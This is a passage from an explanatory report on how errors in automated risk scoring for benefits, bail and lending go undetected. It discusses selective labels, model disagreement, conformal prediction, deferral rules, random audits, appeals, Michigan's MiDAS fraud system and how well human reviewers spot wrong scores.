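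Most of the groups contained only a handful of patients, so this comparison is only suggestive. The researchers also compared larger groups of patients with the same total score, and found clearer evidence that doctors could tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Overall, the score was still highly competitive with the doctors.

The limit comes from the inputs and applies to people too. A caseworker who sees only the fields the model uses cannot distinguish the shift workers either. If the office added a question about shifts to the form, a retrained model could distinguish them.

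### Outcomes that go unrecorded

Later outcomes could still reveal a system's errors if the system received them for every case, but often it does not. A court learns whether a released defendant comes back for the hearing, but not whether a detained defendant would have. A lender learns whether a borrower repays, but not whether a rejected applicant would have. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when they exist only for cases treated in a certain way.

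Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, examined 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases. Only 0.01% of defendants whom judges denied bail failed to appear, typically because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. A model that took these records at face value would learn that the people judges worried about most are the most reliable. The researchers tried five ways of handling defendants whose detention had determined the outcome, including those who had not paid their bail:

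- Keep the records as they are, which assumes that these defendants would have appeared anyway.
- Count them all as failures to appear, which assumes that the judges were always right.
- Leave them out, which assumes that they were a random sample of defendants.
- Leave them out but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them, which assumes that the data include everything that influenced the judge.
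- Give them the outcomes of the most similar released defendants, which assumes that people with similar records behave alike.

Nobody can verify any of these assumptions from the data. The choice of assumption changed the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model type did. Testing did not show which assumption was best. All the combinations performed about equally poorly on defendants with known outcomes, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a correlation scale from −100 to 100, and the detained defendants had no outcomes to test against.

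The same gap can distort a tool's reported accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing a model on approved loan applicants gave misleading estimates of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Researchers can sometimes recover part of the missing data. If cases reach judges more or less at random, for example, researchers can learn some of the missing outcomes from defendants whom a lenient judge released but a stricter one would have detained.

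Retraining can make a model's errors worse, because its past decisions affect the data it learns from next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant has a good outcome. Retraining on those outcomes raises the model's one adjustable number to the highest value allowed, because the rejected applicants produce no outcomes that could lower it.

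Checks create a similar loop. If two towns each have 10,000 claims and a true error rate of 5%, an office that checks 4,000 claims in the first town and 1,000 in the second will find 200 wrong payments in the first and 50 in the second. If the training data list every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 2% in the first town and 0.5% in the second. A model trained on these figures will direct more checks to the first town, where staff will then find more wrong payments. The 200 missed cases in the original example also enter the next round of training as correct payments.

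The office could avoid this by counting only checked claims, if it had chosen them at random within each town. In a random audit, staff produce such data by fully checking cases drawn by chance, whatever their scores. DWP's random sample of low-risk advance requests serves a similar purpose. Courts have less room to do this because they cannot easily release dangerous defendants at random.

Even with complete outcome data, a risk score would not show which defendants cash bail would keep from reoffending and which would reoffend either way. Imai and colleagues point out that the score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene.

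### What a single outcome can prove

Suppose a system gives a claim a 30% chance of being incorrect, and the claim turns out to be correct. This does not show that the score was wrong, because seven in ten such claims should be correct. The result is also compatible with a score of 5% or 60%. A single case can refute only a score of 0% or 100%.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who looks at a photograph of a skin condition and correctly judges that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis. The patient turns out to have psoriasis, but the judgement was still reasonable given what the photograph showed.

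Many outcomes together can refute a set of scores. If 1,000 claims score 30%, about 300 should be wrong, and if the cases are independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than 30 or so. A total of 450 would show that the scores were far too low. The statistician Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) also judges forecasts by comparing them with outcomes over many cases. This approach does not require believing that each person has a "true" probability. It also means that a claimant who says "your 30% is wrong in my case" cannot prove it with the outcome alone and needs other evidence, such as a shift rota.

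Disagreement between two models provides another test. Suppose one model scores 400 claims at 20% and another scores them at 60%. The office can check what share of the 400 were wrong, and at least one model's score must be far from that share. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves that developers can repeat this step, correcting a model each time, until the two agree almost everywhere. The method needs outcomes for the disputed cases, and it cannot detect a mistake that both models make, such as giving the shift workers 30%.

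### When equally accurate models disagree

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The two university admissions models that ranked most applicants differently are one example. Such disagreement can serve as a warning about individual cases. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose that developers train many models of similar accuracy and calculate a conflict ratio for each person:

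conflict ratio = (number of models in the minority) ÷ (number of models)

If 70 of 100 models flag a claim and 30 do not, the share of models in the minority is 0.3. This share ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The developers need to vary the training data as well as the models' settings, because in a test on artificial data, models trained on one fixed dataset tended to agree even where both answers were equally likely to be correct.

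Estimates of how often models conflict vary widely. Frohnapfel and colleagues used data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, and compared more than two million simple decision trees. For 52% of people, at least one tree gave a different prediction from the rest. This criterion is easy to meet, because one differing tree in two million is enough. Estimates also depend on how "similar accuracy" is defined. In two of their other experiments, the researchers included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

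Singh and Castillo found much less conflict between models in Catalonia. They built 78 models with similar error rates across groups and accuracy on the training data within about one percentage point of the best they had found. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for the same person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, even though they weighted the inputs quite differently. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

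The models agreed so often partly because they made many of the same mistakes. An office that treated agreement as proof of accuracy would overlook the people they all misjudged. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that the data do not settle the case and that the result depends on which model the office happened to choose. For such cases, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. On the 2019 releases, this wrongly labelled 28% of people who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 43% for a single model of the same type. However, it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%.

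### What uncertainty estimates can catch

Organisations can use measures of uncertainty to choose which cases to pass to a person, which is known as deferral. Deferral works only if the measured uncertainty is high when the score is wrong, and the EDPS warns that a system may fail to hand over an unusual case.

The simplest measure of possible error is the score itself. An office can use calibrated scores to estimate how many errors to expect from chance, but not to identify which cases are wrong. Comparing scores with new outcomes can also show that conditions have changed, though only after a delay. Some models need correcting before their scores are calibrated. Hullman and colleagues note that neural networks commonly output numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but need not match how often the outcome occurs.

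An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, and the spread of their predictions is used to measure uncertainty. The spread helps find learning error, because models with little data tend to diverge. But it does not measure mistakes that all the models share. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of neural networks on artificial data with a known right answer. In one region, the answer followed a complicated curve with almost no random noise. The networks all missed the curve in the same way, so their spread stayed small, and the ensemble's output classified the error as noise in the data. A wrong target or a missing input can cause such shared mistakes in any risk model.

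Conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of possible answers, such as "correct", "wrong" or both. The developers take past cases that the model has not trained on and measure how badly its prediction fitted each actual outcome. They set a cut-off that about 90% of those cases meet, and for each new case they keep every answer that meets it. The set C(x) then contains the recorded outcome with at least the chosen probability:

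P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where α = 0.1 gives 90%

The method works with any model, but it assumes that new cases come from the same mix as past ones. Its guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. Like the tool that flagged no claims, a method that answered "correct" for every claim in the benefit office would exceed a 90% target while missing every wrong payment.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested standard conformal prediction on 15 real datasets, including credit defaults and card fraud. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage of the rare outcome fell below 1% in the worst cases. Setting a separate cut-off for each outcome raised coverage of the rare one by an average of 61.7 percentage points. However, more cases may then get both answers, and somebody has to review those.

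No version can give an exact 90% guarantee for a particular person without assumptions about how the data arise, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains. Hullman and colleagues found that some applied papers nevertheless describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty. All 1,000 flagged claimants would receive the same set, whether or not they worked shifts. The guarantee also applies to the recorded outcome, so it does not help if that outcome is the wrong target. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that the guarantee may not hold for subgroups or after conditions change.

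Detectors of unusual inputs are meant to detect changes in the world more directly. They can catch a nonsensical entry, such as an age of 190, or a new type of claim. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that some common detectors measure the model's uncertainty about which known category fits, while others measure how far its internal representation of the case is from those of past cases. Neither measurement establishes that the case comes from a different population.

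In one experiment, researchers trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The model barely distinguished dogs from cats. A standard detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models, more data and ensembles did not remove the underlying problem. The figures come from image tests and do not carry over to benefit claims, but the reasoning does, because nothing in training pushes a model to learn a distinction that the training does not require. The shift workers' claims would not even look unusual, since their inputs are identical to everyone else's in the group.

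Language models can check their own answers by rereading the case, solving it again or looking for contradictions. This can catch wrong input data, such as a wage on a form that differs from the one on an attached payslip, but it offers no guarantee comparable to conformal prediction's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that language models often failed to correct mistakes in their own answers that they corrected when a user presented them. Models trained with feedback on whether their final answers are right do better. Using a second model to check the answers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

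Better reasoning will make these checks more useful, but a model that rereads a file still has only the information in that file. It may infer from a note about night buses that a claimant works shifts, but if nothing in the file points to shift work, it can at most suggest that someone ask about working hours. If the model asks the claimant directly, the answer becomes an input, and the model can then tell the two groups apart.

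## How a wrongly scored case reaches a person

A caseworker who phones a claimant can find out about irregular shifts, but only if the claim reaches the caseworker. Cases commonly reach a person in five ways. Staff can review every case, or only the flagged ones. Software can refer the cases with the least certain scores to staff, which is called deferral. Staff can also audit a random sample of cases, and the people affected can complain or appeal.

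The table applies each route to the invented benefit office, whose tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, 700 of them wrongly, and misses 200 cases it should have flagged. The last row assumes that the office refuses every flagged claim without a check, that one in ten wrongly refused people appeals, and that 70% of those appeals succeed.

| Route | Claims a person sees | Errors within reach | Errors out of reach |
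|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every claim | 10,000 | All 700 false flags and 200 missed cases, if the file or the claimant reveals them | Facts that nobody records or asks about |
| Review of flagged claims | 1,000 | The 700 false flags | The 200 missed cases |
| Deferral | Those with middling scores | Errors among uncertain scores | Errors among confident scores |
| Random audit of unflagged claims | 134 | About 3 of the 200 missed cases | Most individual errors, and rare kinds of error |
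| Appeal | 70 | 49 of the 700 false flags | Errors that nobody contests, including most overpayments |

All five routes to human review can fail to reveal that a system is predicting the wrong target. If the office's rules count late paperwork as a wrong payment, a caseworker or auditor who applies them will confirm the mistake. An appeal can expose it, but only if the tribunal applies the law instead of the office's definition.

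### Review of every case

When staff review every case, someone sees each wrong score, as at a bail hearing, but how much they can find depends on how long they look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers double-check some food-stamp cases before payment. Checking income alone took them under five minutes a case, and a broader check took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises. At 7.5 minutes each, the benefit office's 10,000 claims would take 1,250 hours, or about nine months of one employee's time. If a thorough check with an interview took two hours, the office would need about 12 employees for a year.

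A quick check can catch a mistyped wage, but probably not a partner the claimant never mentioned. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) lists undeclared earnings (mostly from self-employment), undeclared partners and undeclared assets as the main causes of Universal Credit overpayments in 2024–25. It also reports that DWP's computer systems do not show staff everything the department holds about a claimant, so an employee can miss a fact that is already in another DWP database.

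### Review of flagged cases

Reviewing only flagged claims cuts the benefit office's work by nine tenths. Staff can clear the 700 false flags, but however careful they are, they will never open the 200 missed cases, because those were not flagged.

An office may learn little even about whether its model's flags are correct, as DWP's Advances model shows. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's top official told MPs that staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. In its fairness statistics, DWP counts a flag as correct if an employee then declines the request, even if the request was genuine and the employee was wrong to decline it.

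DWP is now testing a model on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. The programme had seven staff in February 2022 and 3,100 by April 2024, and a contractor later added around 2,600 more. By March 2025, reviewers had checked 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, the National Audit Office reported.

In 2024–25, staff found errors in 20% of the claims the programme selected for review, although DWP had expected 24%. DWP also checks a random sample of claims for its annual statistics, and 24% of those had errors. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that choosing claims at random would have found errors more often. DWP replies that the two figures are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any discrepancy above 10p while the reviews look for larger errors. That objection is fair, but it also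 means that the 20% figure cannot show whether the selection works.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to identify claims for review. DWP says the model will only help select cases and staff will make all decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. The test appears to follow from work the National Audit Office described a year earlier. At that time, DWP had four models in development besides the one for advances. Three targeted the main types of Universal Credit fraud, and the fourth was meant to help staff find and correct wrong claims.

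In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion of those referrals the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. According to UK Parliament records, the minister gave none of these figures and replied only that DWP does not use AI to make direct fraud referrals.

To learn whether the new model selects claims better than chance, DWP would need to check a random group of claims by the same standard as the claims the model selects. It already does this for advances. DWP would also need to check some claims that the model ranks low, because checking only the claims it selects would not show which ones it misses.

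### AI that reads the case file

A risk score shows the reviewer that a case may contain an error, but not what the error is. A language model could instead read the documents and point to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match a payslip. US states have a strong incentive to try this because of a 2025 law on SNAP (food stamps). From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs, starting at 5% of the total. Some could owe more than a billion dollars a year. Marketplace reports that states are spending millions on untested AI systems.

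Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of checking cases before payment, using federal records of errors that auditors had found in 2024. In the risk-based version, a machine-learning model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and reviewers search chosen parts of each case, such as income or housing costs. In the AI version, reviewers check only the discrepancies that a language model has flagged. The combined version starts with the AI flags, taking the highest-risk cases first, and then has reviewers search the unflagged cases in order of risk. The simulation rests on these assumptions:

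| | Search guided by risk score | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes per part of the case | 5 minutes per flag |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Errors covered | Any in the parts searched | 80% of those visible in the documents |
| False alarms | Many searches find nothing | 20% of flags |

With these numbers, reviewing AI flags corrects errors faster than searching does. If three in ten of the searched parts contain an error, ten searches take 100 minutes and correct 1.5 errors on average, or one every 67 minutes. Ten AI flags take 50 minutes to review. Eight of them are real errors, and the reviewer corrects 6.4 of those on average, or one about every eight minutes.

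However, the AI flags can run out before a state gets below the 6% target. Of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6%, 19 got below it with AI flags alone, 25 with risk-based review, and 26 with the two combined. In California, AI flags alone were enough to reach the target, with about a tenth of the staff time of risk-based review. Massachusetts was still above 6% after reviewers corrected all the errors they could from the flags. D.C. missed the target under every method. Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

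The result for AI alone depends mostly on which errors the software can detect. When Chohlas-Wood limited it to mistakes in policy, data entry and calculation, AI alone brought only 14 of the 27 jurisdictions below 6%. When the simulation also gave it the information households left out or misreported, it brought all 27 below 6%. The combined method's result varied much less, from 25 to 27, because people still searched some of the unflagged cases.

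No AI read a real case file in this study, so the 80% detection rate is an assumption. Most states' starting error rates were also lower in the public records than in the official figures, which makes the target easier to reach. The simulation did not measure whether the checks would delay payments or lead staff to refuse eligible households, but it still gives good reason not to rely on AI flags alone.

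### Deferral and its simplest rule

In the simplest version of deferral, every error costs 1 and every review costs c, and the reviewer is always right. Let s be the score, the estimated chance that a claim is wrong. A system that decides alone will choose the more likely answer, so its chance of error is s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller. A review is worth its cost when:

min(s, 1 − s) > c

If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, c is 0.2, and a person reviews every claim scored between 20% and 80% but not those scored at 5% or 95%.

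In the example, the 500 shift workers (10% of their claims wrong) and the 500 other flagged claimants (50% wrong) all score 30%. Since 0.3 is greater than the review cost, c, of 0.2, the rule sends all 1,000 claims to staff. If each review cost 0.35, the rule would send none, and the system would pay all 1,000 claims, 300 of them wrong. Because the two groups have the same score, the rule can't send one without the other at any value of c. The table shows what this costs the office when c is 0.2.

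| Policy for the 1,000 claims | Reviews | Uncorrected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System decides all | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Deferral on the 30% score | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Review only of people without irregular shifts | 500 | 50 | 150 |

The cheapest policy requires knowing who works shifts. Deferral still beats full automation here, because a caseworker who receives all 1,000 claims can ask.

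Deferral does little to catch the 200 missed cases, which make up 2.2% of the 9,000 unflagged claims. If those claims score around 2%, the rule will pass them to a person only when a review costs less than about a fiftieth as much as an error.

The rule becomes more realistic when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose wrongly refusing a claim does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one. For a claim scored at 90%, the expected loss is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for refusal and 0.9 for payment. Both exceed the 0.2 assigned to a review, so the claim goes to a person. If both errors were equally harmful, the system would have refused the claim without review.

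Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get 15% of cases wrong, the effective penalty for a review is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, which is too high to justify reviewing a claim scored at 30%. Lonkar argues for including reviewers' effectiveness and capacity in such rules, and for a separate policy on cases where the software reports no confidence at all. An office that treats a missing value as zero confidence, or as any other number, will send those cases to the wrong place.

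### Learning when to defer

Reviewers are better at some kinds of case than others, so developers can train software to predict where a person will help. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a method of this sort, called learning to defer, in 2018. The training data need three things for each past case: the inputs, the reviewer's decision and the verified outcome. From these the software estimates r(x), the share of cases with inputs x that reviewers get wrong. It then sends a case to a person when:

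r(x) + c < min(s, 1 − s)

Suppose caseworkers are wrong on only 5% of claims with fluctuating income, because they phone the claimant, but on 25% of claims that involve a possible undeclared partner. With a review cost of 0.2, the left side is 0.25 for the first type of claim and 0.45 for the second. If a claim of each type has a score of 30%, the first goes to a caseworker and the second stays with the system. The simpler rule would have treated both claims the same way.

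Learning to defer still cannot separate the shift workers from the others, because both groups have the same inputs. If caseworkers are wrong on 2% of the shift workers' claims and 8% of the rest, the software can only estimate the 5% average. Like the simpler rule, it sends either all of these claims to caseworkers or none of them. But it can learn that claims of this type are worth sending, because caseworkers tend to decide them correctly.

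The data are also hard to get. If staff have only reviewed flagged claims, the office has no record of how well they would judge the other 9,000. It also needs independently checked outcomes. If it treats reviewers' decisions as correct, as DWP does in its flag statistics, it would calculate that they are never wrong and send them too many cases.

### Random audits and how large they must be

A random audit can find missed cases because it ignores the score. In the example, 8,800 of the 9,000 unflagged claims are correct, so the chance of drawing n claims and finding nothing wrong is about:

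(8,800 ÷ 9,000)ⁿ

An office must fully check 134 unflagged claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case, and will find about three on average. If there were only 20 missed cases instead of 200, it would need to check about 1,300.

One missed case proves that such cases exist but gives little indication of how many there are. The office would need about 800 checks to estimate the 2.2% rate to within one percentage point, and those checks would find only about 18 of the 200 missed cases. The audit is mainly useful for deciding whether to change the threshold, the form or the model.

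Sampling can miss errors that affect small groups. If 90 of the 9,000 unflagged claims come from people in some unusual situation, a sample of 134 will include only one or two of them on average. The office can draw extra cases from such a group only if its records show who belongs to it.

An audit also finds only what the auditors look for. In SNAP, state auditors draw a random sample of households every month, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. They can find an undisclosed job that no software would find in the original documents. They also record where each error was and what caused it, which made Chohlas-Wood's simulation possible. The sample contains only households that receive benefits, so finding wrongful refusals requires a separate check.

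In the UK, independent, specially trained staff review randomly selected benefit cases for money that people could be receiving but are not, according to DWP's *Background information and methodology note*. People are unlikely to appeal for an entitlement they have never heard of, so these reviews find errors that appeals miss.

The group of cases a sample is drawn from matters as much as the sample's size. In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration published an audit of 225 people whom staff had referred for possible sanctions, such as a suspension of benefits. The agency had made errors in 168 of these cases, or 75%, according to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*. This is strong evidence about how the agency handled referrals, but it provides no evidence about people whom staff should have referred and did not.

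### What appeals reveal

Appeals are good at exposing missing context because the person appealing often knows exactly what the score left out. A shift worker, for example, can bring a rota to the hearing. But the legal right to contest a decision exposes errors only when people use it.

If the benefit office refuses all 1,000 flagged claims, it wrongly refuses 700 people. If 10% of them appeal and 70% of those appeals succeed, the office receives 70 appeals and records 49 errors. Its error count omits the other 651 wrongful refusals. A manager who divides 49 successful appeals by 1,000 refusals will report an error rate of 4.9%, when the real rate is 70%. The success rate of appeals is not a reliable guide either, because 21 of the 70 appellants lost even though all 70 had been wrongly refused.

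The people who appeal are also not a random sample. People are less likely to appeal if they never received the letter, did not understand the reason for the decision or could not take a day off for a hearing. The 200 missed cases will lead to almost no appeals, unless the mistake left the claimant short of money.

The office can learn much more by reading the appeals than by counting them. Shift workers account for 450 of the 700 false flags, so about 30 of the 49 successful appeals would mention irregular shifts. That is enough to show the form lacks a question about them, and the office could then contact everyone else it refused because of fluctuating income.

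### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Over the next two years, the agency used it to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. MiDAS used fixed rules to find fraud, as Robodebt did to calculate debts, rather than risk scores. But it is one of the few cases in which an agency later checked the decisions that nobody had appealed.

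Court records describe the process, which the parties to one lawsuit called "auto-adjudication":

1. MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. The agency asked employers for weekly figures, but if an employer sent none, the software spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks.
2. If a person appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits, MiDAS flagged the claim and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, to be answered within ten days.
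3. Certain answers, or no answer at all, led to an automatic finding of fraud.
4. MiDAS issued the notice of fraud and started to collect the money.

The averaging had the same flaw as Robodebt's, but over a quarter instead of a year. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency treated the apparent earnings as fraud without evidence that the person had worked in those weeks. An employee could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, but the whole process could also run without an employee, according to the opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*.

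Small differences in bookkeeping were enough to trigger a wrongful fraud finding. According to Northern Express (2025), a claimant named Martin was paid every two weeks at her part-time job, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. She had collected only $2,000 in benefits. She paid some of the penalties out of fear, the state took her tax refund, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until the very end.

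Penalties could reach four times the amount in question, and the state also seized wages. Government Technology reported that MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back to 2007. After that date, only trained staff could make a finding of fraud. By then, lawyers had noticed a surge in appeals, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a full review.

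The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
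| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency reversed 43,928 findings in all, according to MIRS News Service. Another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of all the cases, had gone through appeals. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have exposed only about one error for every nine that the review later found.

Even when an investigator was involved, the agency got more than four in ten cases wrong, by its own later judgement. The figures don't establish that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to send them, and those cases may have been stronger to begin with.

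A progress report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains why. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. It gave these reasons:

- In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.
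- In 15%, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information.
- In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the original decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In 0.5%, the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

Most of these errors came from the averaged wages. Investigators who accepted the average had no reason to doubt the flag. To check the average, they needed weekly figures, which employers were often slow to provide. In the 15%, a conversation with the claimant supplied the missing information.

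Across the whole review, most people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid, as the flag indicated, but had not meant to commit fraud. Comparing two wage records can reveal an overpayment but cannot establish intent, and a multiple-choice form is a poor way to ask about it.

The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants had already sued in 2015, arguing that the state had taken their money without due process. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class action to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, and in July 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. A judge gave the settlement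 final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had stopped the automatic findings, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

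## Whether reviewers notice a wrong score

A person can review a case and still miss the mistake. In Michigan, investigators took part in thousands of fraud findings that the agency later reversed. The EDPS (2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the decisions and is not a mere formality. To know whether its own review meets that standard, an office has to measure how well its staff tell wrong scores from right ones.

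### Measuring a reviewer

Psychologists measure this kind of skill with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to people who oversee AI. For staff who check flagged claims, the measures start from two rates:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of false flags that reviewers clear.
- F, the false alarm rate, is the share of correct flags that reviewers clear.

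Suppose reviewers at the invented benefit office clear 420 of the 700 false flags and 60 of the 300 correct ones. H is then 60% and F is 20%. The theory turns these rates into two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = −½[0.25 − 0.84] ≈ 0.29

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution, so z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The reviewers' sensitivity, d′, measures how well they distinguish false flags from correct ones, and is 0 if they clear both at the same rate. Their criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before they clear a flag. They lean towards upholding flags if c is positive and towards clearing them if it is negative.

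The override rate alone reveals neither number, as three imaginary teams show.

| Team | False flags cleared | Correct flags cleared | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's reviewers | 420 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 48% | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Reviewers who decide at random | 336 of 700 | 144 of 300 | 48% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Equally skilled but more reluctant reviewers | 228 of 700 | 18 of 300 | 25% | 1.1 | 1.00 |

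The first two teams override equally often. The first team's review raises the share of remaining flags that are right from 30% to 46%, while the second team, which overrides at random, leaves it at 30%. The third team overrides half as often as the first but is just as good at telling correctly flagged claims from wrongly flagged ones.

The best criterion depends on how common false flags are and how much harm each mistake does. If both mistakes are equally harmful, then under the theory's usual assumptions it is:

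c = ln(correct flags ÷ false flags) ÷ d′ = ln(300 ÷ 700) ÷ 1.1 ≈ −0.8

Most of the flags are false, so reviewers should lean towards clearing them. With this criterion, the office's reviewers would clear about 635 false flags and 177 correct ones, and make about 242 mistakes. With their present criterion of 0.29, they make 340 mistakes (280 wrongful refusals and 60 wrong payments). If the office ignored the flags and paid everyone, it would make 300 mistakes. Reviewers with real skill can therefore do worse than no check at all if they trust the flags too much.

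To calculate either number, the office has to know which flags were false, so someone must recheck a sample of both the cleared and the upheld claims. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection to model tests of how well employees check an AI's work. A test that counted only the errors people caught would give a perfect score to someone who rejected everything.

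Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, which works only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. The shift-worker example shows how much depends on the first of these three conditions. If all 1,000 flagged claims have identical inputs, a reviewer who sees only those inputs has a d′ of 0. A reviewer who also asks about working hours and clears everyone with irregular shifts will clear 450 of the 700 false flags and 50 of the 300 correct ones, which raises d′ to about 1.3.

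### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. People fail to act on a problem because the system did not flag it, or they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person.

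*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice. The researchers asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, 12 of them with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

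| Recommendation | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with the features of the patient's history behind it | 0.262 |

Wrong advice made the clinicians' choices worse, while the small gain from correct advice could have been chance. The clinicians also did not sense that anything was wrong. Their average confidence was 3.62 out of 5 after wrong advice and 3.67 with no advice. But they did not follow the tool blindly, and they ignored much of its correct advice. The tool's recommendations alone would have scored 0.667, while the clinicians averaged 0.356 when they had them, almost exactly what they scored without help.

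Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found a similar weakness with risk scores. They built one model to predict whether released defendants would be rearrested or miss court, and another for loans. Members of the public made predictions with the model's help. In some versions, participants saw an explanation, received feedback on outcomes, or made a prediction before seeing the score.

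Almost every version of the experiment made people's predictions more accurate. People could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions in any version, and they did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate. They also responded to the score in racially biased ways. The participants were not judges or loan officers, so the experiment does not show how professionals behave.

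The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). They chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to return. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

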